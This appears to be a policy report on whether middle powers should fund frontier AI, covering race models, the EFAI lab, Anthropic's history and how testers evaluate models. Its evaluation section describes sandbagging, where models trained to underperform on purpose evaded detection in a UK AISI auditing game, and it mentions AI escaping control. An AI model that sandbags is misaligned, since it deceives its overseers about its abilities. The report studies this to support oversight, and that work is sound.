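Britain has split its effort across several programmes and has not tried to build a national frontier model. Its Sovereign AI Fund has up to £500 million to back British AI companies and research. One early project, OpenBind, received up to £8 million to produce data on how drugs attach to proteins, which developers of medical AI need and cannot collect from the internet. In November 2025 the government also offered to spend up to £100 million as the first customer for AI chips from British start-ups. It also runs the AI Security Institute. The Sovereign AI Fund is worth less than 0.2% of Leicht's budget, so ministers clearly did not intend it to achieve parity with anyone.

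The question about lag does not apply to a programme that makes no general model, and it is too early to say what the fund and the chip offer have enabled the state to do. Investments in young companies take years to pay off, and American firms have often bought the successful ones, as Google bought DeepMind in 2014. An adviser could reasonably ask what happens to the state's influence when an American firm buys a company the state has funded.

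In November 2026 CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published a roadmap for a medium-sized British open-weight model. The Swiss model Apertus can be used to estimate the compute it would need. Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 chips of the type used to train Apertus, and could repeat the main training run in about ten weeks if it did nothing else. A competitive model in 2026 needs much more work after that run than Apertus received, mostly training on difficult tasks, and the staff would cost more than the electricity. Even so, a medium-sized model is well within Britain's means, and ministers could approve one without deciding whether to enter the frontier race.

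Britain's need for its own model is less clear. As a fallback, it would face the same competition from Chinese open-weight models as any other model behind the frontier. Building it would teach people how training goes wrong. It might also help the testers, more so if good testing requires experience of building models. Researchers can already study Apertus, an open model, so a British team should be able to name something researchers could learn only from a new one.

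### Europe's new lab

The European lab with an initial €1 billion now has a formal founder, the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the Élysée, says the initiative will pool public compute and private investment for "sovereign" AI research. *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026), from the Polish site Benchmark.pl, gives it the larger aim of ending Europe's reliance on American and Chinese technology.

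The budget does not fit that larger aim. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) puts the private commitments at €800 million over five years, or €160 million a year. Leicht would spend at least $750 million a year on 150 senior researchers alone. The public contribution is computing time, which Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) puts at 100 million GPU-hours a year. AI agents write that site's articles from other outlets' reports, and nobody reads them before publication, so an adviser should confirm the figure before relying on it.

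If the figure is right, the lab's yearly allowance of 100 million hours equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, since one chip running nonstop supplies 8,760 hours a year. That is under half a percent of the 3 million chips in Leicht's plan, which would use up the allowance in about 33 hours. The table uses the same measure for the other programmes, including OpenEuroLLM, an earlier European open-model project. OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced that it had received over 10 million GPU-hours across four public supercomputers.

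| Programme | Million GPU-hours | Time Leicht's 3 million chips would take |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B, whole training run | 7 | 2 hours |
| Apertus, main run of the larger model | 9 | 3 hours |
| 1,000 chips for South Korea's teams, one year | 9 | 3 hours |
| OpenEuroLLM, public grant | 10 | 3 hours |
| Britain's Isambard-AI, one year | 48 | 16 hours |
| European Future AI Initiative, one year | 100 | 33 hours |
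| One EU gigafactory of 100,000 chips, one year | 876 | 12 days |

GPU-hours are a rough unit because a new chip does several times as much work in an hour as one from 2020. Most of Europe's public supercomputers use older chips than Leicht has in mind, so the lab's true share is probably even smaller.

However, 100 million hours is a lot by the standards of public research. It is ten times the OpenEuroLLM grant, and the lab would receive it every year. That is enough for about a hundred experiments a year, each using 1,000 chips for six weeks, which suits the lab's stated work of finding new kinds of model. Le Fil IA gives the example of models of the physical world, which learn to predict how objects move and what an action will do, as a robot must. Researchers normally try such ideas at small scale first, where most fail, so a lab can search widely without a giant cluster.

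EFAI may well make a discovery, but someone else will probably have to scale it up. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, commented on a Franco-German plan called the European Frontier AI Initiative, which appears to be the forerunner of EFAI. Its announcement promised the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", and CFG welcomed the promise because that funding would let the lab scale up its own breakthroughs as well as make them. CFG also cited an Epoch AI estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. EFAI has a little over a billion in total, spread over several years.

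The plan has also moved slowly. Its backers intended the forerunner to take shape in early 2026. If the two are the same project, more than a year will pass between the plan and the start of work, long enough for the best models to gain about 14 points on Epoch AI's index. That delay matters little for a research lab, but it would be half the time Leicht allows a frontier project to catch up.

The EU's gigafactories look like the natural place to build that large version. The Commission originally promised four sites to train "the most complex, very large, AI models" (*EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment*, February 2025), and the present tender allows seven. One site running all year would supply nearly nine times the lab's allowance.

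Their funding is less certain than their size. The Commission and eighteen member states hope to raise more than €30 billion, most of it from private investors. Loupia's *IA : Bruxelles débloque 5 milliards d’euros pour rattraper Washington et Pékin* (2026) put Brussels' contribution at €5 billion, but Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reported only about €1 billion committed. The higher figure may be Brussels' planned spending over the life of the scheme. Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories* reported that France plans to add €100 million.

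Even the €30 billion the EU hopes to raise looks too small for seven sites of 100,000 chips each. Leicht's budget implies a price of $92,000 to $100,000 per chip, including its share of the data centre. At that price, the sites would cost $64 billion to $70 billion, about twice what the EU hopes to raise. Some of the sites will probably be smaller, and the operators may buy their chips in stages. The Commission may also have a lower price in mind. An adviser should find out which of these explanations applies, because a frontier project that counted on 700,000 chips in Europe might get only half that number. Stan also points out that the chips would still be American.

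Gigafactories also differ from the other programmes in that they leave the state with a large stock of compute on its territory and an operator that rents it out, but no model or research team. That can be useful to a government that might want to build its own model later, but it doesn't help with the other costs Leicht lists.

### Which programmes had safety as a purpose

What a programme was willing to give up is a better guide to its commitment to safety than its official language, as it is for governments. Nearly every official text about these programmes contains a word such as "trustworthy". The Commission, for instance, called the gigafactories part of a partnership for "trustworthy AI".

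By that measure, South Korea's purpose was independence, and it took that purpose seriously. The ministry eliminated Naver Cloud, which had passed on performance, because too much of its model came from abroad. None of the three parts of the score was for safety, although the expert panel may have considered it. A developer who spent an extra month testing for dangerous abilities would have gained nothing in the ranking and lost a sixth of the six months between rounds. Rules like these create a small race among domestic developers, whatever the government says about safety elsewhere.

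The Swiss gave up some performance so that their model, Apertus, would be lawful and open to inspection. These are good aims, and they overlap with safety, since outsiders can look for faults in a model whose training they can see. But respecting copyright and privacy does not reduce the risk of engineered epidemics or of systems escaping control. Apertus is probably too weak to pose either risk. If the same team had matched the frontier and kept its promise to publish everything, it would have made the weights of a frontier model available to anyone.

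The United Arab Emirates wanted prosperity, prestige and good Arabic-language models. It released its strongest model openly, with some conditions on commercial use. That did little harm in 2023, but it is a poor precedent for a state whose future models might help someone attack a power grid.

EFAI is a more awkward case because its founders talk about both sovereignty and open research, and those aims conflict. If the lab finds a much cheaper way to train powerful models and publishes it, American and Chinese companies can use it at once, with hundreds of times the compute. Europe would gain scientific credit but hardly any independence, and every developer would move faster. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* listed the early priorities of EFAI's forerunner as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents, physical AI and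 world models. All four make systems more capable, and the list does not include research on how to control them.

The lab opens next year, so its founders still have time to change this. They could reserve a fixed share of the 100 million hours for work on control and on how models fail. They could also require a review before the lab publishes any method that would make dangerous models much cheaper to train. Most of its papers would pass this review without delay.

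Britain and South Korea also fund bodies whose main job is to find out whether AI systems are dangerous. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and South Korea opened an AI Safety Institute in November 2024 within ETRI, a state research institute. Neither builds frontier models. Britain's Sovereign AI Fund and South Korea's contest exist for growth and independence. A government can pursue safety alongside those aims, as these two do, but it needs a separate budget and separate measures of success for each, because a programme like Britain's fund could meet all its targets without making anyone safer.

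## Estimating how a new builder changes the race

None of these five programmes is large enough to change the plans of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so they are poor evidence about the harm that opponents of building fear most. A project on the scale of Leicht's would be large enough, but no government can try one out first. Researchers have instead written simple mathematical models of a race whose competitors can finish sooner by taking less care. The models can't forecast a real race, but they show which facts about a newcomer matter, and an adviser can find out many of those facts before a government spends any money.

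### A race in which carelessness helps

Much of this work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources), drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner that chose s = 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

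A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own system works, 1 − e if a rival's system works, and 0 if anyone's system causes a disaster. Here e is enmity, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe success than its own. It ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) treats the maximum capability μ as the difficulty of building the AI compared with the difficulty of making it fully safe. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team gains by cutting corners. When μ is close to zero, the outcome depends almost entirely on cutting corners, so nobody takes precautions.

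Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. The team values its own success e more than a rival's, and either system works with probability s, so winning is worth se more to it than letting a rival win. Its expected gain is therefore εse/μ. But it also adds risk ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = μ/(ne), or full safety if that figure is above 1.

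If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams take more care and the strongest team always wins. A team with capability c chooses s = c/(ne − e + 1), again capped at 1.

If every team knows everything, only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader has a capability advantage of Δ and sets its safety at s. The second team could win by setting its own safety just more than Δ below the leader's, which would give it about s − Δ. If it holds back, it gets (1 − e)s from the leader's probable success. It therefore holds back as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, and the leader sets its safety at exactly that level.

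The table averages each case over all the capabilities the teams might draw, with μ set at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 36% | 39% |

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know about capabilities, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Knowledge also makes reducing enmity less effective. In a four-team race, halving enmity removes all the danger if teams know nothing about capabilities, but leaves more than a third of it if they have some knowledge. More teams mean more danger, with one exception. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a crowded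 race rarely has a weak winner. At μ = 10, going from two teams to three cuts the chance of disaster from 1.3% to 0.7%.

Today's race looks most like the case in the last column. Companies sell their models, outsiders measure them within days, and spending plans are public, although each company has unreleased models that its rivals can only guess about.

### When entry does harm

In the case of complete ignorance, the danger depends on the number of teams, n, times their enmity, e, and entry does harm if it raises that product above μ. A fourth team joining three at an enmity of 1 raises the product from 3 to 4. To offset the newcomer, every team's enmity would have to fall to 0.75. A careful state can't bring that about just by being careful, because the enmity includes OpenAI's toward Google. It could help by merging its project with those of other states, since a single European effort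 would add one team instead of the three added by separate French, German and British efforts.

With open information, a newcomer's effect on the race depends on its capability relative to the other teams. Suppose the leader has a capability of 1.8, the second team has 1.2, and enmity is 1. The leader's margin of 0.6 gives it a safety level of 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. An entrant at 0.9 changes nothing. An entrant at 1.5 becomes the second team, halves the leader's margin and raises the chance of disaster to 70%. An entrant at 2.0 takes the lead by only 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. To make the race safer, a newcomer would have to lead by more than 0.6, which is beyond any middle power.

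The cheaper options, a research lab or a follower model, add nothing to the danger as long as they stay well behind the second-best developer and do not help that developer catch up. A frontier project would not meet the first condition because it is meant to compete at the frontier.

The top companies still take some precautions that a newcomer could erode. They test their models and hold some back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Supporters of building could answer that these companies are already so close that another can't make things worse. That would be true in the model, where a leader with no margin takes no precautions. Since real companies do take them, either their enmity is well below 1, or the law, their customers and their consciences restrain them in ways the model leaves out.

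### A careful newcomer

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same level of enmity and mention varying it between teams only as a possible refinement. Supporters of building need that refinement because they argue that the newcomer would be unlike the others, and the same method can accommodate it.

In one example, three teams each have an enmity of 1, μ is 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A fourth team then joins with an enmity of 0, meaning it does not mind who succeeds as long as nobody causes a disaster. It still wants to win, because its system would be safer than theirs. Cutting safety would improve its chance of winning but make its system riskier if it did win. Its best choice is to set its safety 0.4 above the others', which is almost complete safety, and it then wins about one race in ten.

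With the newcomer in the race, each of the other three is less likely to win and so has less to lose by taking risks. They cut their safety from 0.67 to 0.60. The overall chance of disaster rises from 33% without the newcomer to 36% with it. It would have fallen to 29% if the other three had not reacted, and it would be 50% if the newcomer were like the rest.

In this model, being careful removes most of the harm from entry, but the careful team would still have done better by its own standards to stay out. The margin is small enough that modest changes to the assumptions could reverse this result. A careful team with far more capability than its rivals would win more often and make the race safer, but a middle power would start with less capability.

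### What later models add

In Armstrong's model each team chooses once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many rounds, in which teams follow or ignore precautions each time and share a fixed market in proportion to their speed. Teams that ignore precautions move faster but risk getting caught and earning nothing from that round. Suppose that ignoring precautions doubles a team's speed. If one of two teams does so, its market share rises by a third, from a half to two-thirds. If one of four does so, its share rises by 60%, from a quarter to two-fifths. On those earnings alone, the chance of getting caught must exceed 25% to deter a team in a race of two and 37.5% in a race of four. Each new builder therefore raises the chance of getting caught that is needed to deter teams from ignoring precautions.

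*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a similar game in which the chance of disaster grows with every precaution the winner has skipped. That risk builds up over a long chase, which is what a state that enters late faces. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. They were volunteers playing for small stakes, not governments, but the finding agrees with the theory. In Armstrong's model, when teams know only their own strength, the weak ones take the least care. Likewise, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which considers two states, the frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap.

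This matters for the assumption that the newcomer will be careful. A government may be careful when it approves the budget but much less careful three years later, when its model is a year behind and an election is coming.

Most work on states still leaves out middle powers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two equal players and lists smaller sovereign states among the participants it omits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broader but less exact, warning that countries may trade safety for speed, particularly if they think others are not taking comparable measures.

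In other models, competitors can slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a full pause to racing at full speed. The danger depends on how far the leading model is ahead of what safety research can handle. If the danger is low enough, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or slowing down together can last. Faster progress in safety research favours slowing down, although even very fast progress does not rule out racing. A country that pays for safety research and shares the results might therefore slow the race without entering it.

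Models of this kind also complicate Armstrong's finding about information. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises one by Fudenberg and Koh, in which hidden capabilities make a shared slowdown harder to sustain. Not knowing each other's capabilities makes firms safer when they can only react to one another, but firms that might agree to slow down need to see whether the other is doing so.

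Gan, an economist at Texas A&M, has made the most detailed recent estimate of how an extra competitor changes the race. In Gan's model, each lab decides how much of its compute to spend on making models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Labs that finish earlier are more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all.

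| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common limit on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The levels in this table are not forecasts, because Gan adjusts the model until three labs produce 75%, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports a case that starts from 25%. The direction of the changes is more informative than the levels. Adding a third lab raises the figure by 22 points, and adding a fourth raises it by only six, because by then the labs are already putting everything they can into research.

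Whether a new lab speeds up the others depends on how the model assigns danger. Gan first spreads a fixed amount of danger across all the labs, so each extra lab bears a smaller share of the harm it causes and has less reason to hold back. In a second version, each lab brings its own fixed amount of danger, and the labs' incentive to rush for the prize peaks at three labs and then declines, so a fourth can lead the others to slow down. Total danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated, but because there is one more dangerous project, not because the others speed up.

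An adviser should want to know whether a newcomer does harm mainly by frightening its rivals or through its own systems, because its good conduct would prevent most of the harm from its systems but hardly any of the harm from frightening rivals.

Gan's figures also allow a rough estimate for a late starter. A one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a newcomer two years behind three level leaders would have about a 5% chance of winning the prize. The project would give companies little reason to rush unless it began to catch up, as it is meant to.

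Supporters may hope that a careful builder would set an example. Gan tests something close to this by having one of the three labs cut its research to the level that would be best for all of them together. The other two then reduce the share of their compute spent on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. But this result is for an existing lab that slows down, and a newcomer that holds back would still add a lab to the race.

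### The Manhattan Trap

All these models assume a race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask whether a state that understands the stakes should want to race at all. They consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The case for racing assumes that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this assumption but argue that it defeats the case for racing.

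If superintelligence would let one state disarm another, a nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system able to overpower the strongest armies would also be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and a race leaves less time to learn how to control it. If the project succeeds, the few people in charge of it would hold the same advantage over their own parliament and courts. Katzke and Futerman think this concentration of power could end the democracy the project was meant to protect.

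They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma. Each state would rather that nobody raced, but if another state races, it is better off racing too. In their example, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and the state it leaves behind gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, which contradicts their text.)

With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11% chance that its rival will too. That threshold rises with more builders. If one racer is enough to ruin everyone's restraint, and the state treats its rivals' choices as independent, it needs at least a 33% chance that each of two rivals will hold back, or 48% for each of three. A middle power that becomes able to race gives the others one more party to trust, which makes holding back harder to justify even if the middle power never does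 anything wrong.

The payoffs are only illustrative and are open to fair objection. Leaders who believed they could control a superintelligence might prefer having it alone to a world without it, and racing would then be their best choice whatever the other side did. Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on leaders taking the dangers seriously, and many governments that call AI a strategic technology have yet to show that they do.

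Among middle powers, the argument applies most strongly to a government that wants a frontier project because it assumes the first to finish will dominate the rest. The same assumption makes the project a target. The argument doesn't apply to a government that only wants reliable AI for its hospitals and ministries, but such a government doesn't need a frontier project.

### Two companies that began as careful entrants

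No middle power has yet built a frontier system for safety, but two companies started with something like that purpose. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for everyone's benefit, without pressure to make money. Its 2018 charter promised that OpenAI would stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project with compatible values that came close to human-level AI first. OpenAI is now one of the three companies racing at the frontier.

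Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with the technology, though personal conflicts also played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. It says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and delayed its release, partly to avoid speeding up the field. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. When Anthropic's shares started trading in November 2026, it was one of the leading frontier developers.

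On 18 November, the day before those shares began trading, a group organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and says the company warns of self-improving AI yet "races to build it first". The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want AI built as fast as possible, so hostility to Anthropic does not imply concern for safety.

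The organisers' charges are more specific. *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports their claims that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, has lobbied to weaken safety bills, and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. Those commitments were part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company must slow down or strengthen its safeguards. By contrast, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic has always worried too much about distant catastrophes and too little about the ordinary harm its products do now.

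In response, an Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company set out to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful and show that careful companies can succeed. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September and accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, it said that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But Fortune (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and is not clearly on track to get one.

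There is some evidence for a race to the top. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well these measures work over time. Anthropic's example may have encouraged this adoption, but nobody can say how much, because we can't observe what would have happened if its founders had stayed at OpenAI.

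The dropped commitment to pause is harder to dismiss. In Gan's model, one lab's voluntary pledge does not last because that lab gains by speeding up again. Anthropic made such a pledge, became one of the leaders, and withdrew it. One case proves little about the theory, but this is the closest case to what a safety-minded government would be attempting.

A state project would have some advantages, since it would not need to raise money from investors and parliament could write a duty to pause into law. But the company at the centre of Leicht's plan, which is modelled on the American labs, would face many of the same pressures as Anthropic. A strict government also does not guarantee careful domestic developers. The EU leads the world in AI regulation, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) placed Mistral last on safety and gave it a failing grade, along with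 xAI and DeepSeek.

### Did rivals speed up when DeepSeek arrived?

DeepSeek is the best natural test of how leading companies react to a newcomer. In January 2025 the Chinese company released R1, an open-weight model that reasoned nearly as well as OpenAI's best public system. Within a week, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed the competition and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

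The events that followed were less dramatic. OpenAI released its next reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but it had announced in December that the model would come out around the end of January. Before R1 appeared, Microsoft had already set out its plan to spend $80 billion on data centres that year. Epoch AI's index rose steadily, with no visible bend when DeepSeek arrived.

A steady trend is only weak evidence that rivals did not react, since progress might have slowed without the new competitor. The trend also tracks capability, while the worry is about how careful developers are. Still, the result fits Armstrong's open-information case. DeepSeek moved up behind the leading companies but not between the top two, so the leader's margin did not change.

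There is better evidence that leading companies watch how careful their rivals are. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it could adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A careless newcomer could therefore lead OpenAI to lower its standard, whereas a careful one would not trigger that rule. This gives the builders' case some support, but the framework shows only what a company will admit to in writing. A company that feared losing its lead could hurry without invoking any clause.

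### The threat of sabotage

A frontier project might also provoke an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, expect rivals to sabotage any state's aggressive bid for dominance through AI. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and argue that it could keep the peace by making such bids pointless.

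Katzke and Futerman reach a more pessimistic conclusion from the same logic. They think a state can avoid a serious risk of war over its project only if its rivals do not grasp what is at stake, cannot see the project, or expect to win the race themselves. The first condition removes the reason to race, and the third requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. The second, secrecy, is no more promising, because rivals can detect a very large project from its electricity use, supply chains and researchers' movements.

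The project also faces a choice between exposure to theft and exposure to attack. If spies can steal its results, rivals keep pace easily, but if they can't, rivals have more reason to use force. Security tight enough to stop spies would also put off good researchers and concentrate the work in a few places, which are easier to attack.

Most of this would apply to Leicht's coalition. Its data centres would be as hard to hide as any American company's, and many of its members have no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Britain and France do, but probably neither would threaten nuclear war over a secretly sabotaged computer network. An attacker also has easier methods than missiles, and Washington would need only an export order to disrupt the project.

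The threat of sabotage grows with the project's chance of success. Nobody has reason to sabotage Apertus, or a model that copies last year's abilities, because neither would give its owner power over anyone. A frontier project would become a target when it started to work, after its backers had spent most of the money. The budget should include the cost of protection from the start, but Leicht's table omits it.

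Sabotage could also make the race less safe without stopping it. A project that expects an attack will want to finish sooner and tell outsiders less, which makes its work harder to check. The threat of sabotage restrains racing only if states know which projects would provoke an attack and can show that theirs is not one of them. A new builder adds another project that everyone else has to watch and might misjudge.

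### Drawing people and chips away from others

Supporters also argue that a careful project would take chips and researchers that careless companies would otherwise have had. Gan's model cannot test this argument because it gives every lab its own compute, however many labs there are. Gan contrasts this assumption with work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who assume a fixed pool of resources across the industry and find that splitting it among more labs shifts it towards speed. The supporters' argument requires a fixed pool, but a fixed pool favours them only if the newcomer behaves differently from the rest.

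The supply of chips is partly fixed because makers can't expand output quickly, as Microsoft's late deliveries showed. Leicht's chips and data centres would cost about $70 billion to $75 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend in 2026. Even if every chip the coalition bought left another buyer without one, the effect on the whole industry would be modest. Smaller firms, universities and cloud customers would probably lose chips before richer buyers such as OpenAI or Google did.

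In the open-information race, the effect also depends on which team the newcomer takes capability from. In the earlier example, the leader was at 1.8, the second team was at 1.2, and the chance of disaster was 40%. A newcomer that stays in third place but takes 0.2 of capability from the second team widens the leader's margin and cuts the chance to 20%. If it takes the same 0.2 from the leader, the margin shrinks and the chance rises to 60%. A coalition that hires mainly from the most advanced company, as an ambitious recruiter would, could therefore make the race more dangerous.

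Unlike chips, researchers take their opinions with them when they move. Those most likely to leave a careless company for a careful public project are the ones who argue for caution inside the company. Anthropic's founders, for example, had no say at OpenAI once they had left. A project that gathered the world's most careful researchers in Paris or London might produce a careful lab but leave several less careful ones ahead of it.

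The argument is stronger if the project hires engineers who would otherwise have worked on making models more capable, and has them work on control instead. That would slow the careless companies a little and speed up safety research. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster safety research pushes firms towards pacing. A research lab could do the same without entering the race, though it would need to pay well. At the salaries Leicht expects, a hundred senior researchers would cost $500 million to $800 million a year. That is several times the yearly private funding of Europe's new lab, but a small fraction of the cost of a frontier project.

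## Testing whether good evaluation needs a home-built model

A government frontier project would make the AI race more dangerous, so it needs a large benefit to justify it. Supporters often mention evaluation first, because they think a state without its own model lacks the skill and access to test other developers' models. Their argument about skill is stronger than the one about access, because owning one model does not give a government access to anyone else's.

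Evaluation also covers several jobs, and they need different kinds of access.

| Task | Access it needs | What owning a frontier model would add |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model questions | Ordinary paid use | Almost nothing |
| Drawing out hidden ability | A version without safeguards, before release, and permission to train it further | Practice, which open-weight models also give |
| Inspecting its insides | The weights, or a developer willing to run the experiments | Practice on a system of the same size |
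| Studying how training produced a behaviour | Training data, logs and saved versions | People who have run such training themselves |
| Judging the developer's safety argument | Confidential documents, and staff to question | A better sense of what the documents leave out |

Testers evaluate a model by giving it problems with known answers, or a simulated computer network to break into, and counting its successes. A paid account is enough for most of this. UK AISI has also published its Inspect toolkit and parts of the software behind its own tests, so another government can start cheaply. However, the companies' safeguards can hide a model's abilities, because a released model may refuse a question about viruses that it could answer well. Testers of dangerous abilities therefore want a version with the safeguards off before the model's public release.

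Hidden ability is harder to measure. A model can fail a test because the tester asked badly, or because it is sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. In December 2025 UK AISI published an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. One team trained some existing models to underperform, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Further training on a single correct example restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Testers therefore seem to need permission to train a model further, which a developer can grant without the government building its own.

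Researchers with the weights can watch the numbers a model computes and look for patterns that accompany, say, lying. They can then suppress a pattern and see whether the behaviour changes. A developer could run these experiments for the testers or let them work on its own machines, which is safer than handing over a copy because each copy gives thieves another target. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, said that the companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

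To find out how training produced a behaviour, investigators need the data, the rules for rewarding the model, and the versions the developer saved during training. People who have trained large models know where to look, which is the best argument for a government building its own. But investigators can learn this without a frontier model, by practising on the published training history of Apertus or on other people's training logs, as South Korea's auditors did.

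The last task is to judge a safety case, a developer's structured argument that its system is safe enough to use. Experience at a frontier company helps here too, because it makes an evaluator more likely to notice a missing test. A government can hire people with that experience, as the British institute did with Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### What the British institute can do without a model

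The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best case for judging how far testers can get without a home-built model. It opened in 2023 and had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), says in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that it has more than a hundred technical experts. No other government body that regularly tests frontier models has more money, according to 凤凰网's *英国拨款1亿英镑建AI生物安全实验室* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. In October 2026 the Treasury promised it another £120 million (about $160 million), roughly a three-thousandth of Leicht's budget for a frontier project.

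UK AISI cannot compel developers to give it access to their models. Developers share models before release by agreement, and the institute offers them a partnership in return. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements". Such agreements do not guarantee thorough testing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers say they now get far less time with models before release, and that computing costs are rising.

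The version testers see may also be weaker than the final one. *cyber lack of security and ai governance* describes a substantial gap between the early Mythos Preview that AISI first reviewed and the final version. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the institute tested a newer version on its two simulated networks a month after the launch. The model completed one network in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had finished before, in three of ten. Testers therefore need to retest a model as it changes, and an owner would have to do the same with its own model.

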